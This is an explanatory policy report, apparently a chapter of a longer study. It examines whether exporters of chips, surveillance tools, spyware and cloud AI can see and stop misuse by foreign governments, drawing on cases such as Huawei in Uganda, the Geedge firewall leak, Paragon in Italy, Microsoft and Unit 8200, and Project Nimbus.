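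In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

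Foreign buyers may worry less about whether tracking chips is feasible than about whether the tracking feature is also a backdoor. CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, notes in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill's text says it must not be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch".

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to none, according to the bill tracker wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the vote came a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. In July, senators planned to add the Act to the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article republished by Senator Banks's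 office. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip measures that lawmakers want in the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The Chip Security Act had not become law by then.

### What a chip's location leaves unknown

Even perfect location data would not show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a processor in a Singapore data centre could be running cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The location data would be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, an investigator would need the data centre's customer records and would have to find out who was behind each customer. The Commerce Department's November rules on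 remote access are partly a response to this problem.

A chip's location also does not show what program it is running. A health ministry could buy a cluster for reading X-rays and lend it at night to the security service to sort intercepted messages. The exporter cannot track a model by tracking the chips it first ran on. If the ministry copies the weights to processors from another country, location checks will still show the original chips in the approved building.

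## What happened when surveillance technology was sold abroad?

Even if an exporter knows where its equipment is, it still has to find out what the buyer does with it. Companies have sold cameras, internet filters and phone-hacking software to foreign governments for years. Public records of some of those sales show how a few buyers used the technology and whether the sellers noticed.

### Who buys surveillance AI?

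*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, a working paper by four economists including Beraja and Kao, provides the broadest evidence on buyers. It covers trade in facial-recognition technology between 2008 and 2021.

No customs office records this trade separately, so the economists compiled their own list of deals. They began with 1,300 sources cited in a 2019 report by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, and found that 313 of them described real deals. They then searched the websites and press coverage of the companies in that report, and of others from a financial database of 2,878 surveillance-AI firms. The final list has 1,636 deals between 36 exporting and 136 importing countries. China was the exporter in 250 of them and the United States in 215.

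China exports a lot of most things, so the economists compared surveillance AI with 16 other categories of advanced goods, such as robotics and genomic products. For each pair of countries, they recorded whether any trade took place. They then calculated how much more likely China was than other exporters to sell surveillance AI, and subtracted the same gap for the other goods. After adjusting for distance and the size of the economies, they found a difference of 47 percentage points, or 17 when comparing China with the United States alone. The comparison mixes two kinds of record, because the data on AI deals come from company announcements and the data on other goods come from official trade statistics.

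Among the 100 largest economies, mature democracies averaged 18.2 deals to import surveillance AI, while autocracies and weak democracies averaged 8.5. The second group bought more from China (2.2 deals against 1.6) and less from the United States (0.8 against 2.4). Beraja and colleagues say that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import surveillance AI, but they mean relative to the other advanced goods these countries buy. These countries are 3.8 percentage points less likely than mature democracies to import those other goods from any given exporter, but almost as likely to import surveillance AI.

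China is 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, relative to its other advanced exports. American sales do not follow this pattern, and Chinese aid does not explain it. Three of the 23 American companies in the data had restricted such sales, starting in 2018, but the Chinese pattern also appears in deals made before then, although it is weaker and less certain.

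Autocracies and weak democracies also buy more from China in years of unrest. When unrest is one standard deviation higher, the chance of a Chinese deal that year rises by 7 to 10 percentage points, depending on which other factors the economists adjust for. The rise appears only in the same year, not in the two years after, although the paper's abstract describes these imports as "following" unrest. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from just above zero to about 19 points when every adjustment is included.

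Mature democracies show no such rise, and neither do imports of American surveillance AI or of China's other advanced goods. Imports of Chinese weapons follow a similar pattern. This fits the idea that worried governments buy tools of control, and the economists read the timing as a sign that unrest causes the purchases. But yearly data cannot show whether the unrest or the purchases came first within a year, and a disputed election could lead to both. The measure of unrest is also broad, because it counts news reports of demands and disapproval along with protests and violence.

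The effects of the purchases are even harder to establish. Elections deteriorated more in autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. Beraja and colleagues suggest that both the purchases and the deterioration may result from a government's move towards tighter control, and they do not claim that the technology caused the decline. American sales were associated with a similar decline, though that estimate is less precise. Of 21 countries that bought an above-median amount from China in times of high unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five.

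A list of announced deals also omits sales that both sides kept secret and what happened after each deal. Some of the customers were private firms, and an announcement does not show whether the police ever switched the cameras on or whom they watched. Evidence on those questions has to come from individual cases.

### City cameras: Huawei in Uganda

In a *turnkey* system, the supplier builds the whole network, including cameras, cables, servers and control room, and hands it over ready to use. The supplier's engineers often stay to maintain it. Huawei has sold many of these systems under the name "Safe City", and Uganda's police bought one for $126 million.

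In August 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei technicians in Kampala had helped Ugandan intelligence officers get into the phone of Bobi Wine, an opposition politician. The officers had failed to read his encrypted messages, so they asked the Huawei staff who worked alongside them for help. What they learned from the phone helped them stop his planned rallies. Huawei denied that the company or its employees had taken part in hacking. The newspaper found no sign that Huawei's executives in China knew of the help, or that any special feature of Huawei's equipment had made it possible.

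If the report is right, the engineers who came with the cameras mattered more than the cameras. A government short of skilled staff could ask the foreign engineers in its building for favours that no contract mentioned, and an inspection of the equipment would have found nothing wrong.

The cameras also had political uses. In November 2020, after deadly protests over Wine's arrest, Ugandan police said they were using camera footage to identify suspects. Some suspects may have committed crimes, while others may only have attended a protest. The police who ran the camera system also decided who belonged in each group.

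Suppliers' claims about crime deserve as much scepticism as their claims about accuracy. Huawei credited its system in Kenya with a 46 percent fall in crime in 2015 in the areas it covered. In 2019 the American think tank CSIS compared this claim with police statistics and found a smaller fall in Nairobi and a rise in Mombasa. Neither set of figures shows whether the cameras worked, because crime changes for many reasons and a new control room may lead people to report more of it.

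### How many of the alarms are right?

A police force can learn much more about a face-matching system by measuring its alarms. Suppose the system scans 1,000,000 faces a day, including 100 of people on a watchlist, and detects 90 percent of those 100. The table shows the alarms it would raise in a day at two error rates.

| | One false alarm per 10,000 scans | One false alarm per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|
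| Correct alarms | 90 | 90 |
| False alarms | about 100 | about 1,000 |
| Share of alarms that are right | about 47% | about 8% |

A seller could describe both systems as accurate. With the first, officers are right in nearly half of their stops. With the second, eleven of every twelve people stopped are innocent, which comes to about 365,000 wrongful stops a year if officers act on every alarm. An agency has to measure the false-alarm rate to know which system it has.

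The force cannot tell which system it has from the number of alarms alone, because 1,090 alarms in a day could also mean that more wanted people are in town. Officers can check with little effort by drawing 50 alarms at random and establishing who each person was. They should find about 24 correct alarms with the first system and about four with the second. To measure how many people the system misses, the force can put photographs of 100 volunteers on a test watchlist and have the volunteers walk past the cameras.

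A commuter who passes ten cameras a day would set off a false alarm about once in 1,000 days with the first system and once in 100 days with the second. In practice, the false alarms are likely to involve people who resemble someone on the list, and officers may stop the same person repeatedly.

### Internet filters: the Geedge leak

Geedge Networks, a Chinese company founded in 2018, sells governments a version of the Great Firewall, the system that filters China's internet. Fang Binxing, widely known as the father of that system, co-founded the company and is its chief scientist.

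Geedge's customers became widely known because its files leaked. *Geedge Cases* (Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues, 2026) reports that the group Enlace Hacktivista published 572 gibibytes of documents and code on 11 September 2025. By then, reporters and rights groups had spent almost a year studying 100,000 of the documents, according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025). The files show that the company worked in Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Myanmar and Pakistan.

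Geedge's main product sits in the data centres of internet providers and inspects their traffic. It can identify and block the sites and apps people use, including VPNs, which hide a user's activity from the network. Justice For Myanmar's *Silk Road of Surveillance* (2025), a report by an activist group, found plans and diagrams for 26 data centres belonging to 13 companies in Myanmar. The data centres feed two command centres run by the military government's cybersecurity agency. The system can also link traffic to an individual subscriber and locate a phone from the mast it is using.

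According to Tong and Cai's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* (2025), local officials choose what to block through a simple interface, while the vendor, Geedge, keeps the core software closed and updates it from China. Internet providers used to buy a filter, load a list of banned websites and leave it alone, an expert told The Globe and Mail (*Leaked files show a Chinese company is exporting the Great Firewall’s censorship*, 2025), but now the vendor sends a team.

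In Myanmar, Geedge's technicians inspected the network in 2022, trained officials and demonstrated how to block VPNs. The documents provide for three years of free support, with monthly updates and visits from technicians. After that, the ministry is expected to buy a package that includes two on-site Geedge engineers. In April 2024, technicians at the operator Mytel tried to fix a network fault connected with the system but lacked the skill, and staff from the cybersecurity agency had to come and help.

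How much Geedge could see probably varied by country. InterSecLab, a digital forensics group that studied the files, found that the system relied on remote management by staff in China and that Geedge shared data about its clients' internet users with students at MesaLab, a Chinese state research laboratory. Sheffey and colleagues add some support for the finding about data sharing. The laboratory's files contain long lists of website names that seem to come from taps on live networks, and some carry Geedge's code for Ethiopia. But in Myanmar, Justice For Myanmar believes, the network used to manage the system was probably cut off from the internet. Engineers on site could still have seen a great deal.

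Tong and Cai report that Geedge also keeps a shared database of VPN servers and similar tools, compiled from all its deployments. If one government identifies a server that people use to get around censorship, the others can block it almost at once. Each client therefore helps censor the others' citizens, whether or not its officials know it.

The updates also brought faults. *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak* (Ablove, Walker and colleagues, 2026) was the first analysis of a core component of a national firewall. Risky Bulletin's *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall* quotes its finding that one database update made a central program restart, which the researchers took as a sign of poor checking. A ministry that cannot read the code would see the interruption but not its cause.

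The evidence on harm is less complete than the evidence on capability. Geedge gave Myanmar's government a list of 55 apps to block first, including the messaging service Signal. Sheffey and colleagues tested website names from the leak and found 3,131 blocked in Myanmar and 113,796 in Pakistan, though their tests could not show whose equipment did the blocking. As of December 2025, Tong and Cai knew of no direct evidence that officials had used Geedge's technology to target particular activists. Such targeting might leave no direct evidence, since a person arrested after a VPN search is unlikely to learn how the police found them.

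Geedge and the Chinese authorities did not answer The Globe and Mail's questions. Frontiir, an internet provider in Myanmar backed by British, Norwegian and Danish development money, denied having Geedge's hardware. Justice For Myanmar and InterSecLab say the files show that it did. The owner of ATOM, another operator, said it did not conduct unlawful mass surveillance but would neither confirm nor deny that outside systems were present.

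Geedge had at least two ways to put pressure on a client that misused its products. It could stop updates and support, and it had used licensing software from a subsidiary of the French company Thales to set time limits on clients' access. Thales says that Geedge's product does not need this software to work. Myanmar's licences, however, came with "long-term authorization". None of the published accounts describes Geedge suspending a government for misusing its products, which it had sold for censorship.

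### Spyware: Paragon in Italy

Spyware vendors say they sell only to vetted governments, for use against criminals and terrorists. The client chooses whose phone to hack, but vendors say they can cut off a client that breaks the rules.

The Israeli company Paragon sold its Graphite spyware to Italy's foreign and domestic intelligence services. In January 2025, WhatsApp warned roughly 90 people that someone had targeted them with it. Francesco Cancellato, editor of the news site Fanpage, was the first to speak publicly, according to Ynet's *Paragon spyware scandal deepens as Italy faces cover-up allegations*. Italian law forbids even the security services from using spyware on registered journalists.

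Paragon had ended its contract with Italy by 6 February, according to *Owner of spyware used in alleged WhatsApp breach ends contract with Italy* (Kirchgaessner and Giuffrida, 2025). In June COPASIR, the parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, published findings confirming that the services had used Graphite on Luca Casarini and Giuseppe Caccia, two activists who help migrants at sea. The committee considered this lawful. But it could not establish who had targeted Cancellato, according to *Graphite Caught* by Citizen Lab, the University of Toronto group that found traces of the spyware among the activists.

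Paragon and Italy disagree about how the contract ended. Paragon says it offered the government and parliament a way to find out whether anyone had used its system against Cancellato, and ended the contract when they declined. The offer was to check the logs of the agencies' Graphite systems, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Paragon, contract with Italy terminated over cancelled case*. The article quotes COPASIR's report as saying that the agencies first suspended the software and then decided to terminate the contract "in any case".

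Italian sources called the end of the government's ties with Paragon mutual and said that opening the logs would have exposed sensitive data, according to TechNadu's *Spyware Maker Paragon Cuts Ties with Italian Government Amid Graphite Scandal*. The security services told reporters that Paragon's method was too invasive, according to the Reuters Institute's *Two Italian journalists’ phones were infiltrated with spyware*. COPASIR denied knowing of any offer, according to Amnesty International's *Italy* (2025).

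Paragon wanted to look like a vendor that enforces its rules, and an intelligence service has real reasons to keep a foreign company out of its records. Paragon's offer to check the agencies' logs suggests that it could not tell from its own systems whether they had hacked Cancellato. The government instead accepted the agency heads' word that they had not.

NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the better-known Pegasus spyware, has a longer record of suspending clients. It too says that it does not monitor clients' daily use of its spyware, though their contracts require them to hand over records if it investigates. In 2021 it reported that it had cut off five customers for misuse since 2016. The number was ten, according to later documents from WhatsApp's lawsuit against the company.

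In one of these cases, NSO acted before anything was public. In August 2020 it passed on a warning that someone might have used Pegasus on the phones of Princess Haya, the former wife of Dubai's ruler, and her lawyer. It later said it had ended the customer's contract. An English court found that the ruler's agents had probably done the hacking, which he denied. A Citizen Lab researcher had independently spotted the attack and got word to the princess's lawyers the same day.

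### What has vetting by vendors prevented?

The table compares the three cases. "Stop" means ending the misuse, which the buyer could always do by choosing to.

| Case | Who could see misuse | Who else could stop it | Who did | Who first made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's city system in Uganda | Ugandan officials; Huawei's technicians, for anything they helped with | Huawei, by withdrawing its staff | Nobody, as far as is known | The Wall Street Journal |
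| Geedge's filter in Myanmar | The cybersecurity agency; Geedge's engineers while they had access | Geedge in part, by ending updates and support | Nobody, as far as is known | Justice For Myanmar |
| Paragon's spyware in Italy | The intelligence services; Paragon only if they opened their logs | Paragon, by cutting them off | Paragon and Italy each claim to have ended the contract | Cancellato, after WhatsApp's warning |

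The public did not learn of the problem from the supplier or the buyer in any of the three cases. Justice For Myanmar (2024) used an earlier set of leaked documents and company records to name Geedge more than a year before the large leak. Without WhatsApp's warning, Cancellato would probably not have known there was anything to report.

Vetting has prevented some sales and ended some abuse. NSO says it has turned down hundreds of millions of dollars in business over human rights concerns, and the ten customers it cut off lost Pegasus, which is hard to replace quickly. But these figures come from the company, and outsiders cannot check how many clients it should have refused or how long the ten misused Pegasus before losing access.

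A vendor that vets a client before a sale is predicting what a government will do for years afterwards. Italy would pass almost any such vetting, because it is a democracy with courts and a parliamentary committee that oversees its intelligence services. Checking the logs later might have helped, but the contract gave Paragon no way to get them except by threatening to leave, and it lost that leverage once it left.

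A vendor's departure may also do little for the people under surveillance if a less scrupulous competitor is ready to take over. The Canadian company Sandvine supplied Pakistan's web-monitoring system until 2023, when it left amid growing scrutiny. The Globe and Mail reports that Geedge quickly replaced it and apparently reused some of its installations. Sandvine, now called AppLogic Networks, says that any reused hardware was ordinary and had no special capability. The United States put the company on a sanctions list in February 2024 and removed it that October, after it had left several dozen countries and promised to focus on democracies.

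In Pakistan, the new system was better than the old one at detecting and blocking the tools people use to get around censorship. Geedge was one of several foreign suppliers. Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025) traces the country's surveillance and censorship technology to companies in Germany, France, the United Arab Emirates, China, Canada and the United States. One company's refusal to sell would have had the most effect if the others had also refused.

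## Can a cloud supplier see and police what a government does with its AI?

Paragon could not tell whether Italy's agencies had hacked a journalist, because the agencies kept the logs. A cloud supplier should be able to see much more, because it owns the machines its customers use. It can see how much data a government stores and which services the government uses. But it has usually promised not to read the government's files, and in some cases it is unable to.

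### What the supplier can observe

A cloud company has to measure its customers' use to bill them, and its staff learn more when they help customers with problems.

| What the supplier can see | What it may reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts and bills | Which ministry or unit is paying | Who uses a shared or resold account |
| Storage volume and location | That a customer keeps a very large archive, and in which country | What is in the archive |
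| Services used, such as transcription or face-matching | The kind of work | Whose voices or faces, and why |
| Timing and number of requests | A surge on the night of a protest | Whether the surge has an innocent cause |
| Support requests and engineers' messages | Sometimes the purpose, in plain words | Anything the customer keeps to itself |

These records are more useful for ruling out innocent explanations than for proving misuse. Suppose a police force sends 2 million hours of audio a month to a transcription service. If its 5,000 officers each record 100 hours of interviews and patrols a month, that accounts for 500,000 hours. The supplier cannot tell from the bill where the other 1.5 million hours come from, but it has good reason to ask.

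Contracts usually forbid the supplier to read a customer's files except to provide the service or obey the law. Encryption can make reading them impossible, but a supplier that holds the keys can still decrypt them. If the customer encrypts the files before uploading them, the supplier cannot read them, but its cloud cannot transcribe or translate them either. *Confidential computing* partly solves this problem by using chips that shield data from the machine's owner while a program works on it.

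A company that hosts a language model can often see more, because requests normally reach the model in readable form. In 2025 OpenAI by default kept requests sent through its programming interface for up to 30 days to check for abuse, although approved customers could opt out. That October it reported banning accounts with suspected links to Chinese government bodies. Their users had stated their purpose in the requests, which asked ChatGPT for proposals to monitor social media. A ministry that asks a model to assess a visa application also reveals the task, but the supplier cannot tell whether officers then treat the applicant fairly.

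Privacy terms also protect recipients. A supplier that was free to read an intelligence unit's files could read a health ministry's patient records too.

### Microsoft finds no misuse, then finds some

Microsoft sells Israel's defence ministry software, engineering help, AI services such as translation, and its Azure cloud. After press reports and staff protests, it reviewed this work and hired an outside firm to gather more facts. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken the company's terms.

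In the same statement, Microsoft said it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or see into the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supply. So the finding covered only part of the ministry's computing. No Azure for Apartheid, a group of current and former employees, demanded the full investigative report, according to Fortune.

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had used Azure to store recordings of millions of phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. It had investigated jointly with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* draws on interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and on leaked Microsoft documents. The unit's commander had met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late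 2021 and won his support for a separate, customised area of Azure. Microsoft engineers then worked with the unit daily to build it.

Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. The people who later investigated for Microsoft could not test either claim because they did not listen to the calls.

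The leaked documents suggest that Microsoft's Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025. The journalists estimated that this is enough space for roughly 200 million hours of audio, but they could not tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200. The same space would hold about seven months of high-definition video from 1,000 street cameras. A Microsoft accountant who noticed the figure could not have told from it whether the data was calls or video.

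Some of Microsoft's local staff may have known more than the accounts showed. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that the unit had informed executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary that its own servers were full and that the files were audio. "You don't have to be a genius to figure it out," the source said. Microsoft replied that it had never known of the surveillance of civilians, and that Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the 2021 meeting. After publication, the Israeli army said Microsoft had not worked with it on storing or processing data.

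Microsoft's later findings are hard to reconcile with that denial. On 15 August it hired the law firm Covington & Burling to examine the Guardian's allegations. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some services to a unit of the defence ministry. The review had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith explained in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the evidence came from Microsoft's own records, including financial statements, emails and staff messages. He thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments.

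So Microsoft already held relevant evidence during its first review, but missed it or did not see its importance. In that review, it checked broadly whether the technology had harmed people or the ministry had broken the rules. In the second, it looked for a particular unit, type of file and kind of surveillance. A supplier's records may be good enough to confirm a precise allegation even when a general search of them finds nothing.

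Microsoft also found a way to act without reading the files. According to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, it gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms. The customer, who knows what the files contain, then has to explain its use. This works only if the contract lets the supplier suspend the service and the supplier is prepared to lose the business. In internal documents from 2023, Microsoft had valued the partnership with Unit 8200 at hundreds of millions of dollars over five years.

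### What the cut-off changed

Losing access to some Microsoft services probably had little effect on Unit 8200. Israeli military officials said the unit had backed up its data beforehand and lost nothing, Fabian reported in *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data*. Officials also told Israeli media that there was "no damage to the operational capabilities of the IDF", according to Berger (2025) in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*.

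These officials spoke anonymously and had an interest in playing down the damage, but their account is plausible. Fifty days passed between the Guardian's first report and Microsoft's announcement. Moving all 11,500 terabytes in that time would take an average speed of about 21 gigabits a second, which a large data centre can manage. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the Guardian reported that the unit planned to move the recordings to Amazon's cloud. If it did, the surveillance continued without Microsoft's involvement.

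Most of the relationship also continued. A spokesperson for No Azure for Apartheid called the decision "significant and unprecedented" but said Microsoft had disabled only a small subset of services to one unit. The ministry kept its Office and Windows licences. Berger asks where a company should draw the line, and whether Microsoft should also worry about the unit's use of Word and Excel if it objects to the surveillance programme itself and not just to hosting it.

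Israel is a highly capable recipient. Unit 8200 trains some of the country's best engineers, and one source told +972 Magazine that buying its own servers would have cost significantly less than using Microsoft's. The unit rented storage because it had run out of space, and it could leave Microsoft's cloud within weeks. The case therefore tests how much a supplier can see rather than how skilled the recipient is. A small interior ministry might hide its purpose from a cloud company just as easily, since hiding it depends on privacy terms and encryption, but the ministry might have no backup and nobody to move the data.

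### The final report and its critics

Microsoft published its final report on 4 June 2026. Microsoft repeats that neither the company nor its outside investigators ever accessed the ministry's content, and that Covington's findings had not changed since September. It then lists five changes:

1. stricter reviews before the company signs contracts connected with national security;
2. a closer look at how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States;
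3. periodic reviews of its rules on acceptable use and national security, when a project or the political situation changes;
4. more guidance for employees on what the rules mean and when to raise a problem;
5. more ways to report concerns, including a channel that accepts anonymous reports.

The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026) gave most prominence to the first change. The second may matter more, because an employee with an Israeli clearance may learn what a project is for and be legally barred from telling headquarters. The Israeli newspaper Globes reported that Microsoft's global leadership had investigated whether the Israeli subsidiary was open enough about the ministry's use of the company's systems. The subsidiary's head left in May 2026, and Microsoft France temporarily took over its management, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft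 tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026).

The five changes rely on asking better questions before a sale and on employees speaking up afterwards. None gives Microsoft a new technical way to detect misuse. Relying on people is reasonable because the decisive information came from them, but it will work only where employees know what the customer is doing and are allowed to report it.

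Critics objected mainly to what the report left out. The Decoder pointed out that nobody had examined the military data, so its contents and its use in operations remained unknown. It also noted that the report did not mention the departures at Microsoft Israel. HG (2026), in *No Azure for Apartheid call out Microsoft ‘sham’ investigation*, reported that the group called the investigation a sham and an attempt at whitewashing. In May, the digital-rights group EFF had credited Microsoft with doing more than its rivals, but wanted to know exactly which services the company had suspended. The June report still describes them only as "specified" subscriptions and services. Without a list, outsiders cannot judge whether Microsoft stopped all the use that broke its terms or only the part the Guardian had described.

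On 7 December 2026, The Rights Forum, a Dutch advocacy group, and the corporate watchdog Eko filed another complaint. They asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate Microsoft over Al Munasseq, the app Palestinians use to apply for Israeli permits to work, travel for medical care or visit family. Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app* reports their allegation that Microsoft's Dutch servers handle the app's monitoring, security and authentication. The groups rely on a whistleblower's copies of internal technical logs, which Amnesty International's Security Lab reviewed.

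If the logs are authentic, this case differs from the Unit 8200 case because the app was public, so the supplier could learn what it was for without opening any customer files. The supplier would only have to know that the app was running on its servers and decide whether its rules allowed it.

### Project Nimbus

Microsoft could suspend services because its ordinary terms applied to the Israeli ministry. Google and Amazon reportedly gave up that power under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract they won in 2021 to supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government, including its armed forces. Leaked Finance Ministry documents, including a final version of the contract, show that neither company may restrict Israel's use of its products, even if that use breaches its terms of service. A company that restricted Israel's use would face legal action and heavy financial penalties, according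 to an investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian that The Wire republished.

According to the Finance Ministry's analysis, Israel may use any service it likes, provided that it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. The companies reportedly beat Microsoft to the contract partly because they were willing to accept these conditions.

Google disputes part of this, saying repeatedly that its terms of service and acceptable-use policy govern Nimbus. But The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* reports that a 63-page overview on Israel's public procurement site states that only "Adjusted Terms of Service" apply. The Finance Ministry calls the adjusted terms confidential, so outsiders cannot compare the two versions. When reporters asked a ministry lawyer in 2021 whether the companies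 could ever end the service, he said that under the tender they could not. Google declined to tell the journalists which of Israel's demands it had accepted. The evidence for the ban on suspension is therefore fairly strong, although the ban's exact wording is not public.

Before the deal, Google expected to have "very limited visibility" into how Israel would use the software, according to a confidential assessment obtained by The Intercept for *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025). Google would also set up a team of Israeli employees with security clearances, who would receive information from the government that they could not share with the company. Some employees might therefore know about a misuse and be unable to tell the company.

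A consultancy that Google hired advised the company to withhold machine learning and AI from the Israeli military. The assessment put the possible revenue at $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027. In 2022 The Intercept reported that the defence ministry had access to Google Cloud's full range of AI tools. A second internal report, written after Google won the contract, noted that Israel could extend it to as long as 23 years, "with limited ability for Google to walk away".

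Another reported clause covers cases where an American or European court orders Google or Amazon to hand over Israeli data and forbids it to tell the customer. According to The Wire, the contract requires the company to send Israel a coded payment within 24 hours of handing over the data. The amount is the dialling code of the court's country followed by zeros, so 1,000 shekels means the United States (+1) and 3,900 means Italy (+39). If that would reveal too much, the company must pay 100,000 shekels, which signals a disclosure without identifying the country.

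Google said the idea that it would evade its legal obligations was "categorically wrong". Amazon said it had no processes for getting around its confidentiality obligations when it received a lawful order. Israel's Finance Ministry said it was baseless to suggest that it compels companies to break the law. Neither Google nor Amazon answered when journalists asked whether it had ever used the code. The documents are evidence of what the contract requires, but not evidence that either company has sent a signal.

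Israel's wish for such terms is understandable, since few armies would let a foreign company's compliance staff decide when their systems stop. But the supplier would still be physically able to cut off service, even if the contract penalized it for doing so. An Israel Democracy Institute article argues that with a foreign provider "servers may be local, but the kill switch sits abroad".

EFF wants Google and Amazon to publish an independent human-rights assessment of Nimbus, disclose how they monitor compliance with their AI principles, and suspend services when there is a credible risk of serious harm, without waiting for proof. If the leaked terms are accurate, suspending services in this way would breach the contract. The companies might also struggle to monitor compliance. Amazon told the journalists that it does not "have visibility into" its customers' workloads.

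### Agreements with governments that have few technical staff

Israel's negotiators knew what to demand and had a $1.2 billion contract to offer. AI companies are also making agreements with governments that have far fewer engineers and much less money. These agreements mostly cover health care, education and office work, and most of what the public knows about them comes from announcements.

In February 2026 Anthropic and Rwanda signed a three-year memorandum of understanding, building on an education project from November 2025. It gives government developers access to Anthropic's Claude models, training and usage credits, and gives the health ministry help with goals such as eliminating cervical cancer. A month earlier, OpenAI and the Gates Foundation committed $50 million in money, technology and technical support to Horizon 1000, which is meant to bring AI to 1,000 primary health clinics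 in African countries by 2028, beginning in Rwanda.

OpenAI for Countries, launched in May 2025, is a broader programme that is also open to richer states. It offers governments a version of ChatGPT adapted to local languages and needs, and help with building data centres on their own territory. OpenAI said it would coordinate these projects with the US government.

The table compares what the three launch announcements offered on four points that matter for oversight.

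| | Anthropic and Rwanda | Horizon 1000 | OpenAI for Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | No testing rights announced; training could help staff run tests | No testing rights announced | No testing rights announced; OpenAI promises to keep improving its safety controls |
| Local control | Government developers can build their own tools on Claude | Technical support for clinics; control of the models not specified | Data centres inside the country; control of the models not specified |
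| Notice of incidents | No terms announced | No terms announced | No terms announced |
| Exit | Three-year term; no announced plan for what follows | Target date of 2028; no announced plan for what follows | No terms announced |

The signed agreements may well cover some of the points missing from the announcements. Where they do not, the supplier's standard commercial terms, which it wrote for businesses, probably apply. A Rwandan citizen whose clinic uses the system cannot learn from the announcements who would have to report a fault, to whom, or how soon.

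Rwanda's training and credits are useful. A government developer who can write programs with Claude can also write the scripts for a 3,000-case audit. The training would do much less to help the government adjust the model, because Anthropic keeps the weights and decides when to replace a model. The benefit for auditing will depend on whether the health ministry assigns people to it or its new developers spend all their time building applications.

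Storing data in a data centre inside the country can bring it under local law, but does not by itself give the government the model weights or the passwords needed to run the system. If OpenAI's engineers operated the models in that centre from abroad, the government would still be using a managed service. A government considering the offer would need to know who could log in, who could block an update, and what would keep working if the company left.

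An AI service could be hardest to give up where it is free or subsidised. Suppose a donor pays for an AI assistant in 400 clinics, and nurses in each clinic use it for 50 patients a day, or 20,000 consultations in total. When the grant ends, the health ministry must find the money, switch to another model, or send the nurses back to paper guidelines they may not have opened for years.

A ministry with few engineers will probably also reveal more to its supplier than Unit 8200 did. The supplier's staff may set up the ministry's accounts, write its first applications and read its error messages, and so learn what the system is for. This could help an honest supplier notice misuse early, but it would also give a foreign company a detailed view of the ministry's work and weaknesses before they negotiate the next contract.

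## How much power does a supplier gain over a dependent recipient?

A health ministry whose nurses have replaced their paper guidelines with an AI system will find it hard to refuse when the supplier raises the price. The supplier has *leverage*, which means it can influence the ministry by threatening to withhold or degrade something the ministry depends on. It may never have to make the threat, because officials who know how damaging a cut-off would be will try not to provoke one.

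### Hubs and chokepoints

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how states get this kind of power from economic networks. Many networks grow unevenly, so that a few hubs have far more connections than the rest. A state that controls a hub can watch what passes through it (the *panopticon effect*) and deny others access to it (the *chokepoint effect*). *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) describes the result as a bargaining advantage that comes from an actor's position in a network.

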